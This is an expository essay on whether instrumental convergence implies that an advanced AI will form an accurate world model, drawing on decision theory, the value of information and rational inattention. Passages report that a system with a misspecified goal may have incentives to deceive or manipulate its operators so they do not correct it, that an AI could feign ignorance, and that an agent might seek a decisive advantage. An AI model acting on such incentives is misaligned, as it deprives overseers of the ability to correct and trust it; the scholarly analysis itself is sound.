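# How accurate an advanced AI's world model must be under the instrumental convergence argument

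## The argument that almost any advanced agent will want to think better

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any aim. The thesis has two founding texts. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. The first tendency he discussed is the drive of such systems to model and improve themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the idea more cautiously. His list of convergent goals includes cognitive enhancement, meaning any improvement in an agent's reasoning, intelligence or knowledge.

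The argument for cognitive enhancement supports accuracy only about matters that affect the agent's decisions, and only where the benefit justifies the resources needed to achieve it. Even if nearly every advanced AI has a reason to think better, it does not follow that nearly every advanced AI will end up with an accurate picture of the world, including the people in it and the AI itself.

### Goals, predictions and intelligence

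A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of a person who wants to stay dry and so has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. That reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or the person would rather get wet. Sharadin describes a view, shared by almost all philosophers, that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.

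To act on a goal, an agent also needs a world model, which is whatever inside the agent lets it predict what the world is like and what its actions will cause. This might be an explicit map or a set of numbers spread through a neural network.

Decision theorists combine an agent's goals and predictions in a single quantity called expected utility. They give each possible outcome a utility, a score for how well it satisfies the agent's goal. To calculate an action's expected utility, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability if the agent takes that action, then add up the products. In decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a delivery robot's only goal might be to arrive soon, with each minute on the road lowering an outcome's utility by the same amount. The main road takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when there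 is a jam, while the back road always takes 35. If the robot puts the chance of a jam at 30 per cent, the main road averages 32 minutes, so the robot takes it.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to calculate the decimals of pi. There are small exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

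Under the orthogonality thesis, an agent can be highly intelligent without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence, an agent far beyond any human in intellect, will have scientific curiosity. An agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake will seek it only as a means to its other goals, so any general pressure towards an accurate world model has to come through instrumental goals.

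### The argument in four steps

The case for cognitive enhancement is short enough to number.

1. The agent has a final goal.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their results and taking the one whose predicted results serve that goal best.
3. Better prediction makes it likelier that the chosen action will succeed.
4. So the agent has an instrumental reason to improve its thinking, whatever its final goal may be.

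Omohundro (2009) strengthened the last step in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk. He observed that a system that improves its algorithms, or how fast it learns within its domain, will perform better from then on. Because one improvement helps with every later decision, self-improvement is unusually attractive to a system that expects to keep acting for a long time.

The weak point is the third premise, because "better prediction" can mean better prediction about everything or only about the matters on which the agent's choices depend. In the delivery robot's case, the two roads take the same time on average when the chance of a jam is 37.5 per cent. If the robot assumes a 30 per cent chance and the true figure is 35, correcting the error would make its world model more accurate but leave it on the main road. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the main road averages 40 minutes,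 and the correction saves five minutes a trip by switching the robot to the other road. The robot could also learn the names of the drivers in the queue, which would add to its knowledge of the world without making any delivery faster.

A fact is decision-relevant if it could change which available action is best by the agent's own goal. Premise 3 is plausible for decision-relevant facts and false for the drivers' names. Sharadin's umbrella example supports the same result, since an agent has no instrumental reason to know something when knowing it promotes none of the agent's goals. So the premises support selective accuracy, which is accuracy about decision-relevant facts with no guarantee about the rest. To conclude that the agent will predict everything well, one has to read premise 3 in its narrow sense, where it is true, and premise 4 in the broad sense.

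A fair objection is that many improvements aren't specific to one subject. An agent that installs a better learning algorithm to learn about traffic also becomes better at learning about chemistry and court gossip. But the improved robot still has to use observations, time and memory to learn about any subject, and nothing in the four premises implies that it has a reason to use them on gossip. The better algorithm reduces the amount of these resources needed to learn each fact, so more facts become worth learning.

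### Omohundro and Bostrom on how far enhancement goes

Omohundro's talk makes the strongest claim about how thorough a self-improving system would be, based on the expected utility theorem of economics. By that theorem, an agent is vulnerable to losing resources, with no compensating gain by its own values, unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person can drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy, without ever being better off. An adversary can exploit similar faults in an agent's beliefs by offering "Dutch bets", which the agent accepts willingly and which are certain to lose it money.

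Competition in markets and in nature tends to remove these faults, but only the ones that some competitor is exploiting at the time. Omohundro expected an AI that examines its own structure to consider "all possible vulnerabilities" and to have an incentive to eliminate every irrationality in itself, provided that this didn't take too many resources.

The theorem concerns the coherence of beliefs rather than their accuracy. Beliefs are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, and coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. A robot that gives a traffic jam a 30 per cent chance and a clear road 70 per cent is coherent whatever the traffic is doing. No bookmaker can use those two numbers to guarantee that the robot loses money, although somebody who knows the road could expect to win money from it over many bets. Updating by Bayes' rule will tend to correct inaccurate probabilities if evidence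 about the road arrives, but the theorem does not require the robot to look for any. An AI could therefore carry out all the self-repair Omohundro describes and remain ignorant of any subject on which it had gathered no evidence.

Bostrom considered the same argument from Dutch bets and denied that it gives agents a strong general reason to remove every incoherence from their beliefs. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of refusing bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and may even gain by saving mental effort. He saw no general reason to expect agents to seek "instrumentally useless forms of cognitive enhancement", because an agent need not value understanding for its own sake.

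Bostrom then listed circumstances in which an agent might prefer to know less. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing afterwards. Some agents might have final goals that involve not knowing certain facts, and others might find ignorance useful in dealing with rivals or partners. He added in a footnote that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions.

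Bostrom's example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. It gives up the equipment for learning because it no longer has to make the decisions that equipment served. An AI that had finished with some domain and was short of memory might have the same kind of reason to delete what it knew about that domain.

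Omohundro and Bostrom are closer than their wording suggests, since both make improvement depend on the resources it takes. Omohundro begins with every possible flaw and leaves out those that would take too many resources to repair, while Bostrom begins with the agent's goals and situation and counts only the improvements that would help. When repairs take almost no resources, the two approaches give much the same answer. Circular preferences may well be that easy to repair, since an agent able to edit itself could perhaps fix them permanently. Gaps in knowledge of the outside world are much less likely to be. Learning the traffic on every road in a country takes a great many observations, and the traffic changes. Omohundro's exception for repairs that take too many resources, which he mentioned in passing and did not develop, therefore limits accuracy far more than it limits coherence.

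Bostrom also wrote that an agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement if its final goals were fairly unbounded, so that it could always use more of what it wants, and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future according to its preferences. This exception is important because many safety researchers worry about precisely this kind of agent. An agent that hopes to direct the future of life on Earth will face a vast range of decisions, and far more facts will bear on them than on a parcel delivery. The value of better thinking is still instrumental, however, so this agent has no more reason than any other to be right about things that make no difference to its plans.

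A modest goal can also lead an agent to form very accurate beliefs about one narrow subject. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and it would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do. It would become nearly certain about those paperclips while much of the rest of its world model stayed the same.

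### Useful to have, rational to pursue

J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) that Bostrom's thesis runs together two claims, that cognitive enhancement would be useful to an agent and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Predictions about what an AI will do depend on the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail.

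His example with an AI is an agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk to you from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia might benefit from having a better mind, but stopping to acquire one would delay your milk, so it would be irrational given Sia's goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims and adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

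Some people answer that enhancement will have low costs for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to rule out. This is correct but incomplete. An improvement may take an hour whatever the agent wants, but that delay would ruin the agent's plan in the milk example and barely affect a project that will last a century. Whether an agent will stop to improve itself therefore depends a good deal on the length of its plans.

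Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, raises a different risk. He argues that an improved AI may threaten the original in the way that smarter-than-human AI threatens humans, so most AIs capable of self-improvement would have good reasons to refrain. This objection is strongest against building a more capable successor and weaker against ordinary learning, since a robot that learns about a traffic jam has not created a rival.

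Gallow also gives a formal argument, in which he assumes that nothing is known about Sia's desires and draws them at random. Every complete way the world might turn out gets a score for how much Sia wants it. Each of these possible worlds has the same expected score, scores above and below that average are equally likely, and the score of one world gives no information about the score of another. He then proves by symmetry that, for any two acts, the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either act. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer any single alternative to "improve your own thinking" as the reverse.

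With three or more options a bias does appear, and if anything it works against enhancement. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let P(W) be the probability that a given act leads to world W. The act's expected utility then has a standard deviation of σ multiplied by √ΣP(W)². The square root is 1 for an act that is certain to produce one particular world, and one half for an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. The expected utility of the more predictable act varies more widely, so that act is more often the best option and more often the worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Enhancing its own mind seems to leave more to chance, because Sia cannot know beforehand what it would choose with a better one. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that allow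 more choices later, but none towards cognitive enhancement.

The best reply came in the online discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. One commenter objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action resembling self-improvement, which is meant to put the agent in a better position later. Gallow answered that his theorem also covers complete plans. If Sia chooses a plan at the outset and sticks to it, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The commenter accepted this but said that it answers the wrong question. One plan might consist of a million small changes to the world, while another might begin by improving technology and then make 999,999 changes, each ten times as large. Almost all of the best plans can begin with the improvement even if random goals favour these two plans equally often.

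The commenter is right that the two statements are compatible. Whether the best plans begin that way depends on the goals. If Sia's scores for whole histories of the world are drawn independently from a single distribution, and each plan leads for certain to its own history, then every plan has the same chance of being the best. Improving first then has an advantage only if more plans start with it. It has a further advantage when similar histories get similar scores, because the ability to push the world further in a welcome direction is then valuable. The commenter did not specify goals of this sort, but allowed any highly random way of drawing them and called the assumptions about desires similar to Gallow's. Others in the discussion criticised Gallow's independence assumption because they expected similar worlds to be valued similarly. Their criticism is reasonable, since an agent that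 is pleased with a million paperclips will presumably be about as pleased with a million and one.

So for agents with long plans and graded goals of this kind, the reply restores much of the original argument but does not widen it. In the commenter's model, an agent uses intelligence to predict the consequences of its actions more precisely, which is again accuracy about things its decisions depend on, so Gallow's point about milk deliveries still holds.

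An earlier formal model does include actions whose benefits come later. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe an agent in a universe made up of separate regions, where actions can use up or produce resources. They argue that the agent will generally gather resources even from a region whose condition it doesn't care about, as long as this eventually yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels do. The result applies to resources, which can include technology in their model, but not to knowledge. The agent in the model always takes the best strategy available to it, so it predicts perfectly from the start and has nothing to learn.

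### Three assumptions that lean on accuracy

Several common ideas in AI safety assume that a capable system will know certain things, such as what people meant by their instructions. Thorstad relies on something like this when he answers a well-known worry of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine told to cure cancer quickly might give everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad argues that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent agent would understand human instructions so poorly. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it refused to infect anybody and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models know what people tend to mean. But they learned it from training on an enormous amount of human writing, not by working out that understanding people would serve some final goal of their own. GPT-4o's answer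 therefore does not show that an agent without that training would come to understand people for the reason the convergence argument gives.

A second assumption is that an advanced AI will find its own errors. Omohundro expected almost every system to model itself very carefully before changing anything, partly because a careless change might alter its goals. His reasoning applies to errors that hinder the system's own goal. If the milk-delivering agent habitually blocks other people's driveways but this never delays the milk, the agent has no reason to look for the habit, even though the neighbours consider it a serious fault.

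The third assumption is that an AI will know what its overseers want. It is often used to argue that AI could be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if human operators make a mistake in specifying a system's goal, the system could well have incentives to deceive or manipulate them so that they do not change it. To act on such an incentive, the system must have some idea of what the operators would do if they noticed the mistake, but it may not need to know much more. Knowing that they would rewrite its goal is reason enough to hide the mistake, and a system could know this with only a very vague idea of which goal they meant to give it.

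## When a fact matters to a decision

The choices an agent faces determine how vague or mistaken it can be without losing anything. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by its own goal if it learns a fact before deciding.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two sites for a dam. Site A is worth 10 if the rock under it is sound and nothing if it is not, while site B is worth 6 for certain. The agent gives sound rock a probability of one half, so site A has an expected value of 5 and the agent chooses B. Now suppose a survey can first establish whether the rock is sound. The agent will build at A and get 10 if it is, or build at B and get 6 if it is not. The expected value rises from 6 to 8, so the survey is worth 2.

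In symbols, let *a* be an action, U(*a*) its utility and *I* whatever the agent observes. E stands for an expected value. Then

value of information = E[ max over *a* of E(U(*a*) | *I*) ] − max over *a* of E(U(*a*)).

In the first term, the agent observes and then picks the best action for what it has seen, while in the second it must pick a single action to use in every case.

If site B's payoff were 11, the survey would be worth nothing, because the agent would build there whatever it learned. The survey would still make the agent's world model more accurate about the rock.

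Weak evidence can be worthless too. When B's payoff is 6, a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 1. A result of "sound" raises the agent's probability to 0.8 and makes site A worth 8, while a result of "unsound" sends the agent to B for 6. The average is 7, compared with 6 for choosing B without a survey. A survey that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, even though it gives the agent better grounds for its beliefs about the rock, because a result of "sound" raises site A's expected payoff only to 6, the same as B's.

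An agent's credence in something is the probability it gives it. With B at 6, the agent chooses B whenever its credence in sound rock is below 0.6, so an agent that says 0.1 when its evidence supports 0.5 builds in the same place and loses nothing. The value of a perfect survey also depends on this credence, *p*. Below 0.6, the survey helps only if the rock turns out sound, when the agent gains 4, so it is worth 4*p*. Above 0.6, it helps only if the rock turns out unsound, when the agent gets 6 instead of nothing, so it is worth 6(1 − *p*). The value peaks at 2.4 when *p* is 0.6, where the agent is most undecided between the sites, and not at 0.5, where it is most uncertain about the rock.

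People may live downstream of site A. If the agent's payoff ignores them, learning how many there are cannot change which site it prefers, so the knowledge is worth nothing to it, however intelligent it is.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

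The proof is short. Multiply each payoff in the dam example by the probability of the rock's being in that condition:

| | Rock sound | Rock unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Site B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best in each column | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Without the survey, the agent must choose one row, and the best row totals 6. With the survey, it can choose the best entry in each column, for a total of 8. The column-by-column total can never be lower than the best row's total, because the agent can still pick the same row every time. The two totals are equal when a single row is best in every column, meaning one action is best whatever the agent learns.

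The theorem is the most rigorous support for the premise that better prediction leads to better choices, but it supports the premise only in its narrow sense. Neth explains in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a rational agent may always accept free information before deciding, but has to accept it only when it is relevant. If the information is irrelevant, the agent has no reason to prefer looking to not looking, and the slightest disadvantage to looking is enough to stop it. The 2026 paper *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* applies the theorem to alignment, interpreting it as showing that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule trusts a better-informed version of itself, provided that version keeps the same utility function.

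Good's guarantee holds only in expectation, so an agent that looks may still learn something misleading. It also rests on several assumptions. Ahmed and Salow emphasise in *Don't Look Now* that "free" means the agent gives up nothing it values, including time and other opportunities. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the observation must not change anything the decision depends on. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses up the match before it is needed.

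The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Neth argues that this requirement is too demanding, because even an agent that always updates correctly can have reason to doubt that it will. Suppose the dam builder suspects that it might read the survey backwards. It would then build at B when the rock was sound and at A when it was unsound, averaging 3. If it thought the chance of this mistake was above 40 per cent, it would do better to refuse the free survey. This exception could matter for an AI that is unsure how a recent change to itself has affected its reasoning.

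In Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample, someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can narrow its position only to the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents each, they can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is an odd number or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before they look, each bet has an even chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the person would buy the bet on even and lose. Since a glance favours the losing bet at every position, a person who knows this beforehand should not look. The example depends on the disputed assumption that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. If the person knew that their evidence left exactly those three possibilities, they could work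 out that the hand was at 53.

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that do not maximise expected utility with precise probabilities. Ahmed and Salow show this for some people who dislike risk, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows it for agents with imprecise beliefs. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions the theorem needs, including dynamic consistency, which roughly means that an agent will carry out the plans it now thinks best. Skyrms adds that the theorem can fail under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would be evidence for. An agent using this theory may refuse a free look at a hidden prize if it expects the look to lead it to a choice that would be bad news about the prize.

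Wheeler describes the standard Bayesian reply that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. This explains the match well, but it is less convincing for Neth's cautious agent, which pays nothing for the survey and worries only about what it will do with the result. If every bad consequence of learning counts as a cost, then calling information free already assumes that it does no harm, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove.

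### Ignorance, error and honest uncertainty

An agent's world model can fail to capture the rock's condition in three ways. The agent is ignorant if the condition of the rock has never entered its model. It has a coarse model if it merges real distinctions, for example by treating all granite alike when some of it is full of cracks. It has a false belief if it is sure that the rock is unsound when the rock is sound. An agent that gives even odds because its evidence is evenly balanced is uncertain but has made none of these mistakes, and it can calculate what it would be worth to find out more.

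A blind spot is a domain where an agent's knowledge is missing, coarse or wrong and the agent has no plan to improve it. A blind spot is harmless if it doesn't hinder the agent's own goal, even if it harms others. The dam builder's ignorance of the people downstream is harmless in this sense, even if the dam drowns them. A harmful blind spot hinders the agent's own goal, because the agent misjudged what was relevant.

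A false belief can be harmless for one decision and harmful for another. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in sound rock, but the agent's credence is 0.2. It builds at B, as it should without further evidence, so the error makes no difference. Now suppose the agent can buy the perfect survey, which would correct the error, for 1. The survey is worth 2, so buying it would leave the agent 1 better off on average. But at a credence of 0.2, the agent values the survey at only 0.8 and declines.

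In the extreme case, an agent that is certain the rock is unsound expects to learn nothing from the survey and values it at zero. An agent has to calculate the value of information with the beliefs it already has, so a confident mistake can remove its reason to check. It also cannot value the answer to a question it has never considered. Under the convergence argument, an agent therefore has a reason to investigate errors that it suspects and thinks might matter. This incentive protects it much less against harmful blind spots, because it does not realise that it has anything to gain by investigating them.

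### What makes a fact relevant

The same fact can be very valuable to one agent and useless to another with a different goal. If the dam builder's goal subtracted 8 from site A's value whenever there was a village downstream, the village would matter as much as the rock, because site A would then be worth only 2 even on sound rock. The village can also matter to an agent that does not care about it. If the villagers could delay construction in court, the agent would have a reason to find out whether they were likely to sue, but no reason to find out anything about their lives that did not affect the lawsuit.

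Relevance also depends on the available actions. An agent that has to build at A gains nothing from the survey, because it has no other site to switch to. Conversely, the survey was worthless with B yielding 11, but a new option can make it valuable. Suppose a new machine allows a taller dam at A that yields 20 on sound rock and nothing otherwise. The taller dam's expected value is 10, so without the survey the agent still prefers B. With the survey it gets 20 half the time and 11 the other half, an average of 15.5, so the survey is now worth 4.5, although neither the rock nor the goal has changed. An agent can include such a machine in its calculation from the start only if it foresees the machine.

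The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. A reliable geological map would make the survey redundant, but existing knowledge can also make a new fact more valuable. Suppose the rock at A is sound only if two buried layers slope the same way, and each layer is equally likely to slope east or west, independently of the other. Learning one layer's slope leaves the odds of sound rock even, so that fact alone is worth nothing. Once the agent knows it, learning the other layer's slope is worth 2. An agent that assessed the two facts separately would discard both, even though together they are worth 2.

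The usual way to calculate the value of information is to assume that an agent already knows everything that follows from its information, however long it would take to work out. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) gives the example of an agent with limited computing power searching for a secret combination. The usual calculation can miss the benefit of information that makes the search easier without changing the agent's beliefs about the secret. A model that accounts for the computation required can put a value on the first 20 digits of the combination, and also on a more powerful computer. This extends the value of information to faster or better reasoning, the kind of improvement Omohundro had in mind.

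### A test that needs no numbers

We can sometimes tell that a fact is worthless without knowing any payoffs or probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with causal influence diagrams. These have a point for each relevant feature of the situation, including the agent's decision and its utility, and arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a feature to the decision means that the agent observes the feature before it decides.

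The test for a fact that the decision does not affect starts by adding an arrow from the fact to the decision. It then checks the paths in the diagram between the fact and the part of the agent's utility that the decision can influence. If the decision and the agent's other observations block every path, the fact has no value, because an agent that knows them could learn nothing more about that utility from the fact.

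Two rules determine when a path is blocked. Along a chain of causes, or where one cause has two effects, knowing the middle point blocks the path because the agent already has any information that would come through it. Where two causes share an effect, the path is blocked unless the agent knows that effect or one of its own effects. For example, rain and a burst pipe may be unrelated, but someone who sees a wet floor and learns that it has not rained will begin to suspect the pipe.

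Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their hypothetical example, race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The model observes gender and high school, and its utility depends on how accurate its predictions are. High school passes the test. Gender fails, and so does race as long as the model knows the school, because race affects the grade only through the school. If the university removes the school from the model's inputs, race becomes worth knowing, so hiding one fact from a system can make another fact useful to it.

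Everitt and colleagues prove that a fact that fails the test is worthless in every situation with that diagram, whatever the numbers. For a fact that passes, they prove only that some set of numbers would make it valuable. In the dam example, the slope of one rock layer passes the test but is worth nothing on its own.

In a diagram of the dam, the number of people downstream and the choice of site both affect how many homes flood, but no arrow leads from flooded homes to the agent's payoff. The only path from the number of people to the payoff is blocked, because two arrows meet at flooded homes and the agent has not observed how many homes flood. Knowing the number of people therefore would not help the agent choose a site, however large the village or the flood. If flooded homes led to lawsuits and lawsuits affected the payoff, a path would be open.

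Everitt and colleagues' test covers a single decision and does not measure how valuable a fact is. It also requires the right causal diagram. An agent whose diagram left out the arrow to lawsuits would conclude, with a valid proof, that it could safely ignore the village. The same diagrams can also show when an agent has an incentive to respond to a variable or influence it, which is different from whether the agent would benefit from knowing the variable's value.

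### Accuracy at a price

Most information is not free, and agents can often choose how much to buy. Suppose the perfect survey costs 1.8 and one that is right 80 per cent of the time costs 0.3. At even odds, the perfect survey leaves the agent 0.2 better off and the rough one 0.7 better off, so the agent should buy the rough survey even though it will be wrong about the rock one time in five.

The economist Christopher Sims built a general theory of such choices, called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a decision-maker whose actions can depend on the world only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) states the hypothesis that the decision-maker receives the signal most valuable for its decision, out of all the signals that carry no more than a given amount of information.

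In the common version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, the agent maximises

E[U(*y*, *x*)] − λ × I(*y*; *x*),

where *x* is the state of the world, *y* is the action, and λ is the price of a unit of information. I(*y*; *x*) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much uncertainty about the world the agent removes, on average, to choose its action. An agent solving this problem never pays to tell apart two signals that would lead it to do the same thing.

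One of their examples gives an exact answer. A manager is setting a price, and the ideal price depends on a market condition *x* that varies with variance σ². The number *a* measures how strongly the ideal price responds to *x*, and *r* measures how much a pricing error hurts. If the variation follows a normal distribution and losses grow with the square of the error, the manager should remove a share ξ of the variance, where

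ξ = max(0, 1 − λ / (2*ra*²σ²)).

Suppose 2*ra*²σ² is 10. If information costs 1 per unit, the manager should remove 90 per cent of the variance. The best level of accuracy falls as the cost rises. At a cost of 5 the manager should remove half of the variance, and at 10 or more it should ignore the market condition.

In this formula, better algorithms reduce λ, which makes more facts worth learning. But if *r* or *a* is zero, ξ is zero for any positive λ, so making thinking easier does not bring the agent any closer to investigating a fact that does not affect its payoff.

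Rational inattention also explains why a coarse model can be the best one. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss a traveller choosing between a train and two buses that differ only in colour. A rationally inattentive traveller has no reason to distinguish the buses. Similarly, an investor may follow an index of many prices and buy or sell the whole portfolio together.

Ignoring facts in this way can seriously harm other people. In another of their examples, an employer decides whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality. The employer directs its attention so that it rarely rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, and most of its mistakes involve borderline applicants. But if its prior expectation is far enough above or below the standard, it decides without examining the applicant. That expectation may come from its beliefs about a group the applicant belongs to. If the employer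 has such low expectations of a group, it rejects even the group's good applicants without examining them, and doing so is the correct decision by its own calculation.

Maćkowiak and colleagues present the theory as a benchmark for repeated decisions, where an agent has had time to learn what to look for. They doubt that it describes a driver's first reaction when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. The theory also assumes that an agent can get information in whatever form it likes, and they cite Sims's counterexample of an oil prospector who can learn what is underground only by drilling a test well. The dam builder may be in the same position. The theory doesn't require an agent's starting beliefs to be correct either. If they are wrong, the agent will also direct its attention badly, so the theory does not rule out harmful blind spots.

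### When knowing hurts

Good's theorem assumes that gathering information changes nothing relevant except the agent's beliefs. This assumption can fail when other people know what the agent can find out, because they may treat the agent differently.

Suppose an extortionist can threaten to damage the finished dam unless the agent pays 5, and the damage would leave the agent 20 worse off. An agent that receives the threat will pay, and gets −5. If the extortionist knows that the agent cannot receive threats, it has no reason to send one, and the agent gets 0. Being able to receive the threat therefore leaves the agent 5 worse off. Being unreachable protects the agent only if the extortionist knows about it. Otherwise, the extortionist might send the threat, receive no payment and damage the dam.

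The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. An online essay, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, quotes his example of a firm that uses a professional agency to collect debts, partly so that debtors cannot reach the firm with pleas or threats. Schelling also pointed out that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. Unlike ignorance, the penalty leaves the victim aware of the demand but removes any gain from giving in to it.

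Most of Bostrom's reasons for preferring less knowledge are cases where an assumption of the theorem fails. Knowledge that takes effort is not free, and if an agent wants not to know something, learning it changes the outcome directly. Strategic commitments, signalling and other people's preferences about what the agent knows can all matter when agents are transparent to one another, which Bostrom notes the usual models leave out. For instance, a company might refuse to share its plans with an AI that could read its rivals' files, but willingly work with one that clearly couldn't. Only the reason based on reliable expert advice is consistent with all the theorem's assumptions, since such advice just lowers the value of finding out for oneself.

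Strategic ignorance is a narrow exception. It gives an agent a reason to block particular channels, such as those that carry threats, but no reason to know less about unrelated subjects such as rock or traffic. Its value also depends on what others can verify. If the agent could secretly read threats but everyone was convinced it couldn't, nobody would send any, so the ability would do it no harm. In such cases an agent only needs to appear ignorant, so an AI's apparent ignorance is weak evidence of what it knows unless somebody can check.

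## What has been proved about the world models agents must have

Several theorems show what an agent's world model must contain if the agent already performs well, whereas the value of information concerns what an agent has yet to learn. If these theorems applied to every capable agent, they would repair the convergence argument, because any capable agent would have an accurate world model whether or not it had a reason to want one.

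The oldest result is the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby set out to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but proved much less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem shows only, under strong assumptions, that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic rule. This rule is the "model", and it may be to do the same thing in every situation. For example, if "high" were always the best setting for a heater, a heater stuck on "high" would count as a model of the weather.

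The recent theorems require more of the agent. Most measure its competence by some form of regret, the gap between what it achieves and what the best possible policy would. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does, given its goal and what it has observed.

### One goal in a changing environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent with low regret under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model consists of a causal diagram, like the ones in the last section, and the probability of each effect given its causes. It predicts the results of interventions, which a record of correlations alone can't do. For example, a weather log may show that roads are often icy when the thermometer reading is low, but you need a causal model to predict that warming the thermometer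 in your hand won't melt the ice.

In this setting, the agent observes some features of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility. Before it decides, somebody may change the environment by fixing a feature at some value, shifting it, or swapping yes for no, or by choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows which change was made but cannot practise in the new conditions. If it still picks the best policy after every such change, its choices determine every causal link and probability among the features that influence its utility directly or indirectly, including features it never observes. The result covers almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the conditions. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a feature that alters how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

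To prove this, Richens and Everitt look for the points at which the agent's best decision changes. For example, suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly saying whether a road will be icy and 0 otherwise, and the unknown probability of ice on a cold night is *q*. Suppose also that every night is cold, but grit prevents any ice on a random share *m* of nights. The chance of ice is then (1 − *m*)*q*, and the best forecast switches from "ice" to "no ice" when this falls to one half. If an optimal forecaster switches at *m* = 0.375, *q* must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. The forecasts alone are enough to work out *q*, because a forecaster who had it wrong would switch at the wrong point.

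Agents that fall slightly short of the best policy must still have an approximately correct causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model of its whole environment can find low-regret policies under all these changes.

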